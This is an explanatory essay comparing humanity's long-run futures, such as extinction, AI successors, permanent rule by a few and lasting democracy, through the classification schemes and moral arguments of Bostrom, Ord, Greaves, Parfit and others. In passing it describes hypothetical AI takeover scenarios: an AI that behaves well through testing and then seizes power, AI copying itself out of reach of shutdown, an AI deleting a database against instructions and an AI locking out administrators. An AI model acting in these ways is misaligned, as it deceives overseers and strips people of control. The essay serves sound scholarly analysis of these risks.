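# Comparing humanity's long-run futures: extinction, loss of control to AI, and the alternatives

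## The futures being compared

Researchers in moral philosophy, economics and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) compare humanity's possible long-run trajectories. A trajectory is the path a civilisation takes over the whole period in which it could exist. Some trajectories end early because humans die out. In others, AI systems replace humans, or keep them alive but make every important decision. A few people might use AI to rule everyone else permanently, or a peaceful democracy might last as long as the Earth stays habitable. Nobody can be certain of avoiding all the bad trajectories, so researchers ask which would be worst and by what standard.

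The order matters because a measure against one outcome can make another more likely. If a single government held all the most advanced AI, the systems might be easier to control, but someone in that government might also be able to use them to hold power permanently. Anyone who favours such a plan is implicitly ranking these two catastrophes.

Choices of this kind became more immediate in 2026. On 3 February, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio released the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). According to the report's summary, some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". These are two very different futures, since marginalised people are still alive. In September, several AI executives endorsed slowing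 AI development for safety reasons, and Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* describes how the argument over extinction then intensified. Someone deciding how much progress to give up for safety needs a view on which losses to prevent first.

### Terms

Most of the bad outcomes are called existential catastrophes. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for desirable development. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, "the destruction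 of humanity's longterm potential". A working definition based on these is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or permanently and drastically reduces it. A nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns would be an example, even if millions of people survived.

"Humanity" has an unusual meaning in these definitions. Bostrom's 2013 paper applies it to all Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. Ord likewise includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring into being. On either reading, every human could die without an existential catastrophe, provided that something worthwhile took over. Extinction here therefore means simply that no biological humans remain, as when an engineered virus kills everyone. A successor is an AI or posthuman population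 that carries on afterwards, whether or not its existence has moral value.

The label "existential catastrophe" also doesn't settle how bad an event is, so a ranking of futures needs some other basis. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if it really were better not to exist, a collective suicide of humanity should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he was counting every premature extinction, including any that some theories of value would treat as relatively benign. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explores using the term for any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She points out that this picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and some philosophers deny that it is.

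Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control with no clear way to regain it, for example after copying themselves into so many data centres that nobody can shut them all down. This wording is close to that of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on the active kind and requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That would seem to include a model that engineers bring back under control the next morning.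 Permanent cases matter most for the long run, and "loss of control" without a qualifier refers to those here.

Disempowerment describes what happens to humans, who survive but no longer decide how the future goes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, define disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and argue that this could happen without any AI system plotting for power. One of their examples is a state that is funded by taxes on AI profits and so has little reason to represent its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, contrasts them with the conventional accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. The term covers both routes, and the gradual one overlaps heavily with what the Singapore document calls passively ceding control.

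AI takeover is narrower, because it requires AI systems to seize decisive power against the will of humans. An example would be a system that behaves well through years of testing and then disables every army's communications. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize decisive power, as a president might after replacing soldiers and police with machines that obey no one else. Tom Davidson (2025) compares how bad the two would be in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Neither term specifies what life would be like afterwards.

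Finally, lock-in is a state of the world that has become practically impossible to change. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the idea for bad futures, including a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. But the word is neutral. A ban on slavery that no later government could repeal would also be a lock-in, and most people would welcome it.

### Six reference futures

These terms overlap, and some describe a route where others describe a destination. Six fixed destinations make the criteria easier to compare:

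1. Extinction with nothing after. Humans die out, and no AI or posthuman population carries on.
2. Extinction with AI successors. Humans die out, and AI systems continue some kind of civilisation, with or without feelings of their own.
3. Human survival under AI control. People live on, in comfort or in misery, but AI systems decide what happens.
4. Permanent rule by a few people using AI. A small group holds power that nobody else can ever take back.
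5. A peaceful democracy that stays much as it is. People vote and keep their rights, while institutions, technology and moral outlook remain close to where they stand today.
6. A peaceful democracy that stays able to change course. People have the same peace and the same rights, and their society can still discover its mistakes and rebuild itself.

The first is the standard case of an existential catastrophe. Whether the second is one depends on the successors. Greaves argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She also lists as an existential catastrophe the harsher form of future 4, in which an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world and leaves most future people with very low welfare.

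Future 3 covers a wide range of outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears rich, from relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth but lose their influence. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it chose. Readers who care mostly about how well people's lives go may find that hard to accept.

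Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a class of existential risk. That class would include a stable world that never comes near the technology it could have had, however pleasant it was. This makes future 5 an awkward case, because most people would call it a success. Futures 2, 3 and 4 carry a different danger, called s-risk, because any of them could contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

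Much writing about AI groups several of these futures together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. Its "extinction doctrine" is the expectation that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI and end up extinct or permanently disempowered. This works well enough as a map of forecasts but is no use for ranking outcomes, because the extinction doctrine covers futures 1, 2 and 3.

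### Likelihood, value and reversibility

How likely a future is, how good it is and whether anyone could reverse it are separate questions, but people often conflate them in public debate. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". His remark, right or wrong, concerns only likelihood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an expert dispute that is also about likelihood. It traces disagreement over loss of control to differing views on what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Someone can think an AI takeover extremely unlikely and still consider it the worst outcome, while someone who expects a takeover may not object to it much.

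In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out an argument by Joe Carlsmith that keeps the first two questions apart. One premise is that misaligned AI systems will seek power on a scale that fully disempowers humanity. Another, which needs a separate defence, is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that one could reject the second premise by arguing that good lives for people who would otherwise not exist add nothing to the world's value, that our descendants would suffer, or that posthuman replacements would be wiser and more numerous. These are real reasons to doubt that futures 1 and 2 would be catastrophes, but they apply much less directly to future 3, in which humans lose power and go on living.

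Reversibility is easier to overlook because the standard scales build it into severity. Bostrom's 2002 paper measures a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, and divides intensity into "endurable" and "terminal". He classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable because, although it would be horrible, humanity could eventually recover. This division is sensible for finding threats to the whole future, but it treats permanence as a measure of badness, and the two can differ. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes in a footnote that where regaining control is impossible, the results would still vary in severity and would not always amount to extinction or catastrophe.

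People also have to guess whether an outcome is permanent. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a worldwide, AI-assisted dictatorship has taken hold. Everything suggests that it will last forever, but the observer cannot be certain. There is far less doubt about the permanence of human extinction if nothing comes after it. Bostrom considers whether another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the billion or so years available. He thinks this is very far from certain, and that there is no guarantee such a species would have the qualities people value.

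An example with made-up figures shows why all this affects decisions. Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities: a 4% chance of extinction with nothing after, a 10% chance of permanent rule by a few, and an 86% chance of a democracy that stays able to change course. They have money for one programme. An extinction programme would cut the 4% to 2%, and a dictatorship programme would cut the 10% to 5%. Either way, the chance of the democracy would rise by the amount cut. Ana and Ben both score extinction at 0 and the democracy at 100. Ana thinks most lives under the rulers would be decent, so she scores that future at 80. Ben thinks it would be no better than an empty world, so he scores it at 0.

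| | Score for permanent rule by a few | Expected gain, extinction programme | Expected gain, dictatorship programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 5% × 20 = 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 5% × 100 = 5 |

Ana should fund the extinction programme and Ben the dictatorship programme, and no further forecasting will reconcile them. The choice flips when a takeover by a few scores 60, where both programmes gain 2 points. Suppose Ben comes to believe that a regime of this kind has a 70% chance of collapsing fairly early and giving way to the democracy. Leaving aside the bad years before the collapse, his expected score for a takeover by a few rises from 0 to 70. The dictatorship programme now gains only 1.5 points, so he should fund the extinction programme too, even though he still thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as he did before.

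### Standards for ranking

The moral disagreement is over the scores, which people assign by different standards. If the standard is how many people now alive die, futures 1 and 2 score the same when the same people die in both, whatever comes after. Total wellbeing adds up how well all lives go, including lives far in the future, so future 2 could rank anywhere from best to worst depending on what the successors feel. People who value the survival of the human species for its own sake have a reason to prefer future 3 to future 2, however well the successors live. Self-government counts against futures 3 and 4 even if everyone in them is comfortable. Reversibility, the chance for later people to correct a mistake, is the only one of the five standards on which futures 5 and 6 are sure to differ.

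The second of these standards rests on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. Bostrom uses a version of this view that he presents as a simplification. He assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. He does not try to settle the underlying dispute. The rival person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

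If everyone alive became infertile tomorrow and then lived out a long life, no later generations would exist. On the total view, their absence would be a vast loss if their lives would have been good. On the person-affecting view, people who never come into existence lose nothing, and the harm is whatever the last generation suffers, such as a lonely old age with nobody to take over its work.

This disagreement can reverse the ranking of futures 1 and 4. On the total view, permanent rule by a few is better than extinction with nothing after it, as long as the lives under that rule contain more good than bad in total. Philosophers who doubt that extinction is so terrible need not agree. Greaves observes that they are still likely to count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. Some of them could consistently prefer extinction to such a takeover.

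## How long-run futures are classified

Researchers classify long-run futures in different ways. For example, Ord's scheme puts permanent dictatorship in a single class, Bostrom's definitions split it between two, and a scheme for AI systems that escape control leaves it out. Much of the difference arises because some authors want to cover everything that could happen to civilisation, while others want to help officials prepare for accidents.

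### The course of civilisation

The broadest scheme is in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* by Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), who wanted to turn the subject into a field of study. It has four types of trajectory. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it significant harm. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth.

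Baum and his co-authors think the status quo is unlikely to last, especially because of slow astronomical processes. The best known is the brightening of the Sun, which will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. The citizens of Future 5, the peaceful democracy that stays much as it is, would therefore eventually have to do something new, such as settling elsewhere or shading the planet, or die out. Someone comparing futures over the next ten thousand years can ignore this, but it matters a great deal on the total view.

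The four types overlap because one depends on whether civilisation changes, another on what changes it, a third on whether it suffers harm and the fourth on where it goes. If AI systems killed everyone and then settled other star systems, that future would belong to three of the types. A technological transformation could also lead to almost any of the six reference futures, good or bad.

### Lost potential

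Bostrom and Ord concentrate on ways humanity could lose nearly everything. Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts these by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching that point. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a form that is hopelessly and permanently defective. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

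Dictatorship can fall into either of two classes. It would count as permanent stagnation if the rulers froze scientific research to protect their position, and as flawed realisation if they perfected every technology, though life for their subjects might be similar in both cases.

Ord instead classifies permanent catastrophes by the kind of world they leave: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one with an intact but terrible civilisation (unrecoverable dystopia). None of the six reference futures matches an unrecoverable collapse. For example, the survivors of a nuclear war might farm for subsistence until the species ends, with no functioning democracy, but also no AI system or dictator ruling them.

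Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains the three kinds on its page about dystopias. In an enforced dystopia, some people, typically the rulers, want the system and impose it on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it. The page gives an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which the rules require everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to help kill anyone who breaks a rule. Every citizen hates this, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

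A desired dystopia is a bad future that most people want. In an example from Bostrom, people hand over more and more work to AI systems or digital copies of minds, until the world is full of brilliant activity but contains no conscious experience. Many theories hold that wellbeing requires consciousness. If they are right, nobody in that world would have a life that could go well or badly, even if the inhabitants insisted otherwise.

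None of these authors used the six reference futures, so the placements below are inferences from their definitions.

| Reference future | Baum and colleagues | Bostrom (2013) | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction with nothing after | Catastrophe | Human extinction | Extinction |
| 2. Extinction with AI successors | Technological transformation, catastrophe or both | No class if the successors thrive; flawed realisation if they feel nothing | No class if the successors thrive; dystopia if they feel nothing |
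| 3. Human survival under AI control | Technological transformation, perhaps also catastrophe | Flawed realisation, unless the result is good enough | Dystopia, if it contains little value |
| 4. Permanent rule by a few | Technological transformation, perhaps also catastrophe | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation | Enforced dystopia, if it contains little value |
| 5. Democracy that stays as it is | Status quo | Permanent stagnation | No class on many moral views, dystopia on some |
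| 6. Democracy that can change course | Technological transformation or astronomical, in time | No class | No class |

Some critics object that this focus on humanity's whole potential leaves out too much. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises research on existential risk for paying too little attention to genocide, and partly blames Bostrom's narrow terms. A genocide that killed millions of people but left humanity's prospects intact would fit none of his four classes. It would still be a serious evil, but anyone who relied on the classes alone could miss it. A permanent ruler who exterminated a minority and treated everyone else well would be in the same row of the table as one who harmed nobody.

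### Who is in control

Classifications of AI futures usually divide them by who runs the world. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Several show how much future 3, human survival under AI control, can vary. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. In "Protector God", the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

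Two scenarios resemble future 4. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligent AI and use the wealth and technology it produces for good or ill, depending on who controls it. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. The scenarios closest to future 6 are two utopias in which people live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploads (digital copies of human minds). Conn's summaries mention the property rules that keep the peace there, but not voting or any way to correct mistakes.

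Sorting the twelve into fewer groups quickly loses information. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, uses three: peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. The zoo scenario doesn't fit well in any of them. Globaia's *How It Could Go* handles it better by plotting 34 futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. A benevolent AI dictator would rank high on wellbeing but low on control, and the zoo would rank low on both.

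Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate control from two other things. Their failure-mode analysis, which traces how an AI-related failure could spread and which safeguards would have to fail, distinguishes:

- biological survival, which ends when no living humans remain;
- civilisational capacity, the organisation, technology and institutions that a viable future requires;
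- human agency, the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

Extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment are separate endpoints, each defined by what humanity permanently loses. The death toll doesn't reliably indicate which of them has happened. A catastrophe might kill billions of people but leave survivors who could rebuild. Permanent disempowerment might happen to a population that remains large, healthy and prosperous.

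Under this scheme, future 5 isn't a catastrophe, because people survive, keep their civilisation running and govern themselves. Future 4, permanent rule by a few, is harder to place. Sienicki and Sienicki describe agency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong human influence, but they don't specify how that influence is distributed. In future 4 some humans have all the influence and the rest have none, so the score could be near 0 or near 1, depending on whose influence counts. Globaia's measure of human control has the same problem.

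The three endpoints can also occur together. If an analyst gives a 90% chance of avoiding each one, the chance of avoiding all three could be from 70%, if the endpoints never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. Multiplying the three figures would give about 73%, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this because the endpoints may not be independent. Ana and Ben avoided the problem because their outcomes were mutually exclusive.

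*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, ranks twelve outcomes from best to worst. The post uses a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone creates a superintelligence, whether it takes over and whether most humans would rather be alive than dead. The top outcome is a world in which superintelligence serves society and respects animals and possibly sentient AI. A world without superintelligence is third, and one where it serves only its creators is fifth. An AI takeover that leaves people better off is seventh, AI tyranny is eighth and "everyone dies" is tenth. The bottom two are worlds where people would prefer to be dead.

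The author calls the order a personal preference, admits to being largely utilitarian and judges each world by the average person's quality of life. The total view, which also counts how many people there are, could give a different order. Some of the boundaries have odd effects. A world where an engineered virus killed everyone before superintelligence existed would rank ninth, as a "major catastrophe", while one where a superintelligence killed everyone would rank tenth, although neither has any people in it.

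### Severity and persistence

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had the more practical aim of giving officials a clearer idea of what counts as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost.

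They plotted those 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Events costing less than about $1.4 billion are called "deviations", such as an AI coding system deleting a database against instructions. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

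Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop operating before people take the systems offline. Events like this could be terrible, but they don't correspond to any of the six reference futures because people regain control. The other four scenarios end in extinction.

The scenarios rarely went into detail about persistence, so Stix and her colleagues used the same cost estimate for both of the graph's measures. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. If the measures were estimated separately, a brief but severe disaster would fall off the diagonal, and so would a comfortable life under permanent AI control. The researchers acknowledge that the two measures aren't always equivalent, and suggest that later work might use health or wellbeing instead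 of money.

Their scale is also logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Extinction is assigned a cost of $550 trillion and a score of 100. A disaster costing a tenth as much would score 93, so the scores look close despite the tenfold difference in cost. $550 trillion is less than $70,000 for each person now alive. That may be a usable figure for economic loss, but it isn't enough to determine how bad extinction is.

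The study leaves out disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. Yet it describes its upper boundary, existential catastrophe, as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future. Future 3 seems to meet that description even if everyone in it is comfortable.

The AI classifications compare as follows, again by inference from their definitions.

| Reference future | Tegmark's scenarios | Stix and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki | *Ranking the endgames of AI development* |
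|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction with nothing after | Self-destruction | Strict, if loss of control causes it | Extinction | 9th or 10th |
| 2. Extinction with AI successors | Conquerors, Descendants | Strict | Extinction, with a possible exception for successors | 10th, or 7th if people die out slowly |
| 3. Human survival under AI control | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Zookeeper | Outside the study | Permanent disempowerment | 7th, 8th, 11th or 12th |
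| 4. Permanent rule by a few | Enslaved God, 1984 | Outside the study | Depends on whose agency counts | 5th |
| 5. Democracy that stays as it is | No close match | Outside the study | No endpoint | 3rd is closest |
| 6. Democracy that can change course | The two utopias are closest | Outside the study | No endpoint | 1st or 2nd are closest |

Most of these schemes draw fine distinctions among bad futures and few among good ones. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests this is because people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. The post distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a process for producing good outcomes. Future 6 is mostly a process, since it guarantees that people can discover their mistakes but leaves open what they will do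 next. Under a scheme that sorts only by final outcomes, it would be hard to tell futures 5 and 6 apart in the early years, when the two societies might look identical.

### Peaceful replacement by AI

Suppose humanity dies out without anyone being killed, because people gradually stop having children. The last humans live long, contented lives, and conscious AI systems, whose lives also go well, carry on an advanced civilisation. Classification schemes differ on whether this is a catastrophe.

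Bostrom and Ord define "humanity" broadly, so for them the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe. Greaves goes further, noting that even AI systems without feelings could replace humans without a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Whether AI successors could have good lives themselves is a separate dispute.

Stix and her colleagues come closest to saying that human extinction always counts as loss of control. It is their main example of strict loss of control, and they make no exception for cases where humanity leaves worthwhile successors. But they only considered scenarios with negative outcomes, so their graph might leave out a peaceful handover.

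In the LessWrong ranking, this future's place depends on how quickly people die out, regardless of how happy their successors are. "Everyone dies" means the population falls by more than 99.9% in the hundred years after an AI takeover, and "takeover" includes any case where AI controls the planet's resources and humans can't regain control. If people died out within that century, this future would come tenth. If they died out over three centuries and lived better than people do today, it would apparently come seventh, as a takeover with good effects for humans.

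Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as existential on the assumption that it also ends humanity's prospects. An analyst who thinks AI successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. Sienicki and Sienicki don't supply a definition, and it would be hard to write one because the AI systems might inherit human values but none of our institutions, or keep every library without valuing anything in them.

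Under the four trajectory types, peaceful replacement is clearly a technological transformation, but whether it is also a catastrophe depends on whether the end of the species counts as significant harm to human civilisation. Globaia's map has no sensible place for it, because both axes measure the condition of humans and no humans would remain.

In Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, AI systems replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people regard them much as proud parents regard a gifted child. "Conquerors" is the violent alternative, in which AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. The two scenarios differ in how humans are replaced, which is independent of how well their successors live. The descendants might feel nothing, despite people's pride in them, and the conquerors might have wonderful lives. Anyone who cares about both the killing and what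 follows it therefore needs four categories instead of these two.

The post on positive visions describes a related group of futures, in which people accept a limited share of the universe from their AI successors in return for survival and flourishing within it. They might govern that share as a democracy like that of future 6, but they would have no say over everything else, as in future 3. It is unclear whether this counts as permanent disempowerment, defined as losing influence over civilisation's long-term course, because people would still have complete control over a small part of civilisation.

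### Value judgements in the labels

Some labels, such as "extinction" in the sense that no living humans remain, can be applied without a moral theory. Greaves calls such definitions purely descriptive and contrasts them with evaluative ones, which depend on how good or bad an outcome is. She shows that the more plausible ways of making "potential" precise require a value judgement, even though the word can seem to describe only what humanity is able to do.

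Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship 0. Humanity's potential remains 100 if it means the value of the best future still possible, but falls to 1 if it means expected value. Greaves prefers expected value, because a tiny chance of escape shouldn't stop such a takeover from counting as a catastrophe. She also considers defining potential as the expected value if humanity follows the best possible course from now on, but rejects this because what people fear in many of these scenarios is that humanity won't follow that course.

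"Flawed" and "dystopia" are more openly evaluative categories, so which futures belong in them depends on the moral theory. The EA Forum's page describes a world where everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with that, but it might count as a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, because a world designed to maximise good experiences would contain enormously more of them. The civilisation of unconscious machines is a catastrophe under many theories, but it may not be one for someone whose main concern is preventing suffering, since nothing in it can suffer.

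A definition that requires a permanent loss can exclude terrible outcomes. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century and tortures them all their lives, after which the world returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value would be as large as in premature extinction. She considers the case unrealistic and thinks the restriction may help researchers focus on real dangers.

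A good classification can stop people from confusing outcomes that share a name. "Extinction" can mean an empty planet or one full of happy machines, and "loss of control" can mean a month without working hospitals or a permanent change of rulers. People who agree on which outcomes they mean still need a standard for judging which is worse. The LessWrong post ranks the branches of its tree by the quality of human lives. Someone who counted AI lives equally and added up all wellbeing could keep every branch but move peaceful replacement from tenth place to first.

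## Moral arguments about how bad extinction is

If a war or an engineered virus killed everyone, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. But other people will survive them, and philosophers disagree about whether and how much that matters.

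### Three outcomes of a nuclear war

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, who compares three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that leaves some survivors, and a war that kills everyone, each worse than the one before. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, a guess that psychologists have since tested. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

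His reason is the amount of time left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up less than a second. Survivors of a war might continue that history, but a war that kills everyone would end it.

A made-up example shows how much the badness of extinction depends on the moral view. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and each person killed loses 40 good years. Suppose also that if anyone survives, civilisation recovers and a trillion more people eventually live for 80 good years each.

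| | From peace to the 99% war | From the 99% war to the 100% war |
|---|---|---|
| Additional people killed | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion |
| Future people who never live | none | 1,000 billion |
| Good years lost, total view | 317 billion | 80,003 billion |
| Good years lost, person-affecting view | 317 billion | 3 billion |

Parfit compared the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people with the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. On the total view, the second difference is about 250 times the first if extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. On the person-affecting view, the first is 99 times the second, because people who never live lose nothing. The total view supports Parfit's claim that the second difference is greater even with about four billion future people, which is roughly thirty years of births at today's rate.

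Parfit's answer depends on the survivors rebuilding. If there were more than about a 50% chance that civilisation would never recover from the 99% war, the first difference, between peace and that war, would be the greater one even on the total view, because the war would already have removed most of the expected future. People who share Parfit's values can therefore disagree with his answer if they disagree about the chance of recovery.

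Parfit notes that two very different groups would support him. Classical utilitarians would count all the happiness that extinction prevents, as the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick did when he called the destruction of humanity the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a sum of happiness. It cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community) and expects the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for his own subject, non-religious ethics, which he thought was the least advanced of the arts and sciences because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

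The second group matters because the total view implies that a future with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than one in which many billions of people live extremely well. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it without creating other problems, but admitted he had not found one. Someone can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still agree with him about the wars, since the future that extinction prevents might be full of excellent lives.

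One attempt to avoid it is the critical-level view, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its value exceeds some positive level. Suppose the level is 10. Adding 1,000 people whose lives are worth 5 each then counts as a loss of 5,000, which is worse than the loss of 1,100 from adding ten people in torment, at −100 each. In *Why prevent human extinction*, James Fanciullo (2024) treats such "sadistic" conclusions as a strong reason to reject the view.

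### Astronomical waste

Parfit considered only the time left on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, added the resources of other stars. He begins by estimating how many people could live there:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
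3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so each computer could run about 10²⁵ human minds at once.
4. All the stars together could support about 10³⁸ minds. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives.

That comes to about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind, he offers a second estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star. Even then, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

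Bostrom thinks this argument favors safety over developing technology as fast as possible. A delay prevents only the lives that people would have lived during it, but extinction prevents all future lives. If settled galaxies last for a billion years, raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. Realistically, people could cause delays of only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put nearly all their effort into reducing existential risk. According to a reference entry on *Astronomical waste*, people who cite the phrase in arguments about the long-term future now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, although Bostrom's paper used it for the loss from delay.

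The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption, because people generally think lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. He also relaxes his usual assumption that the value of lives adds up regardless of when they occur. For example, if diversity is part of what matters and each extra person adds less of it, the conclusion still holds as long as some other important part of value keeps adding up.

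He says that discounting future lives would also be acceptable, but only at a very low rate. At a constant 1% a year, an endless future is worth only as much as 100 years at today's value. An extra percentage point of safety would then justify a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

Another civilisation might settle the galaxies that humans would have settled, so human extinction might not leave them empty. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that this is harder to rule out for larger regions. He uses the Virgo Supercluster because it is a small part of what people might reach but still big enough for his argument.

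### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates two things that someone might object to in human extinction. Going extinct is the process, in which people may die early, in pain or in despair. Being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no people. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or unwanted early deaths. In a framework from 2025, Torres sorts philosophers by what they think about the state:

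- On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, and the absence of people afterwards adds nothing.
- On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, knowledge or art that will never exist.
- On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist.

The positions lead to different judgments even if nobody dies early. In an example from Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. As in the earlier case of worldwide infertility, someone with an equivalence view can object only to any sadness the last people feel. Someone with a further-loss view may see this as one of the worst things that could happen, even though everyone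 involved got what they wanted.

Torres leans towards an equivalence view but thinks that dying out in a catastrophe would be horrendous. Eight billion deaths are more than anyone can properly imagine, and people might feel a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't cause, because they couldn't console each other with the thought that the world would go on. So an equivalence view still gives strong reasons to prevent an AI system from killing everyone, though it gives no reason to object if people freely stop having children.

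### People who never exist

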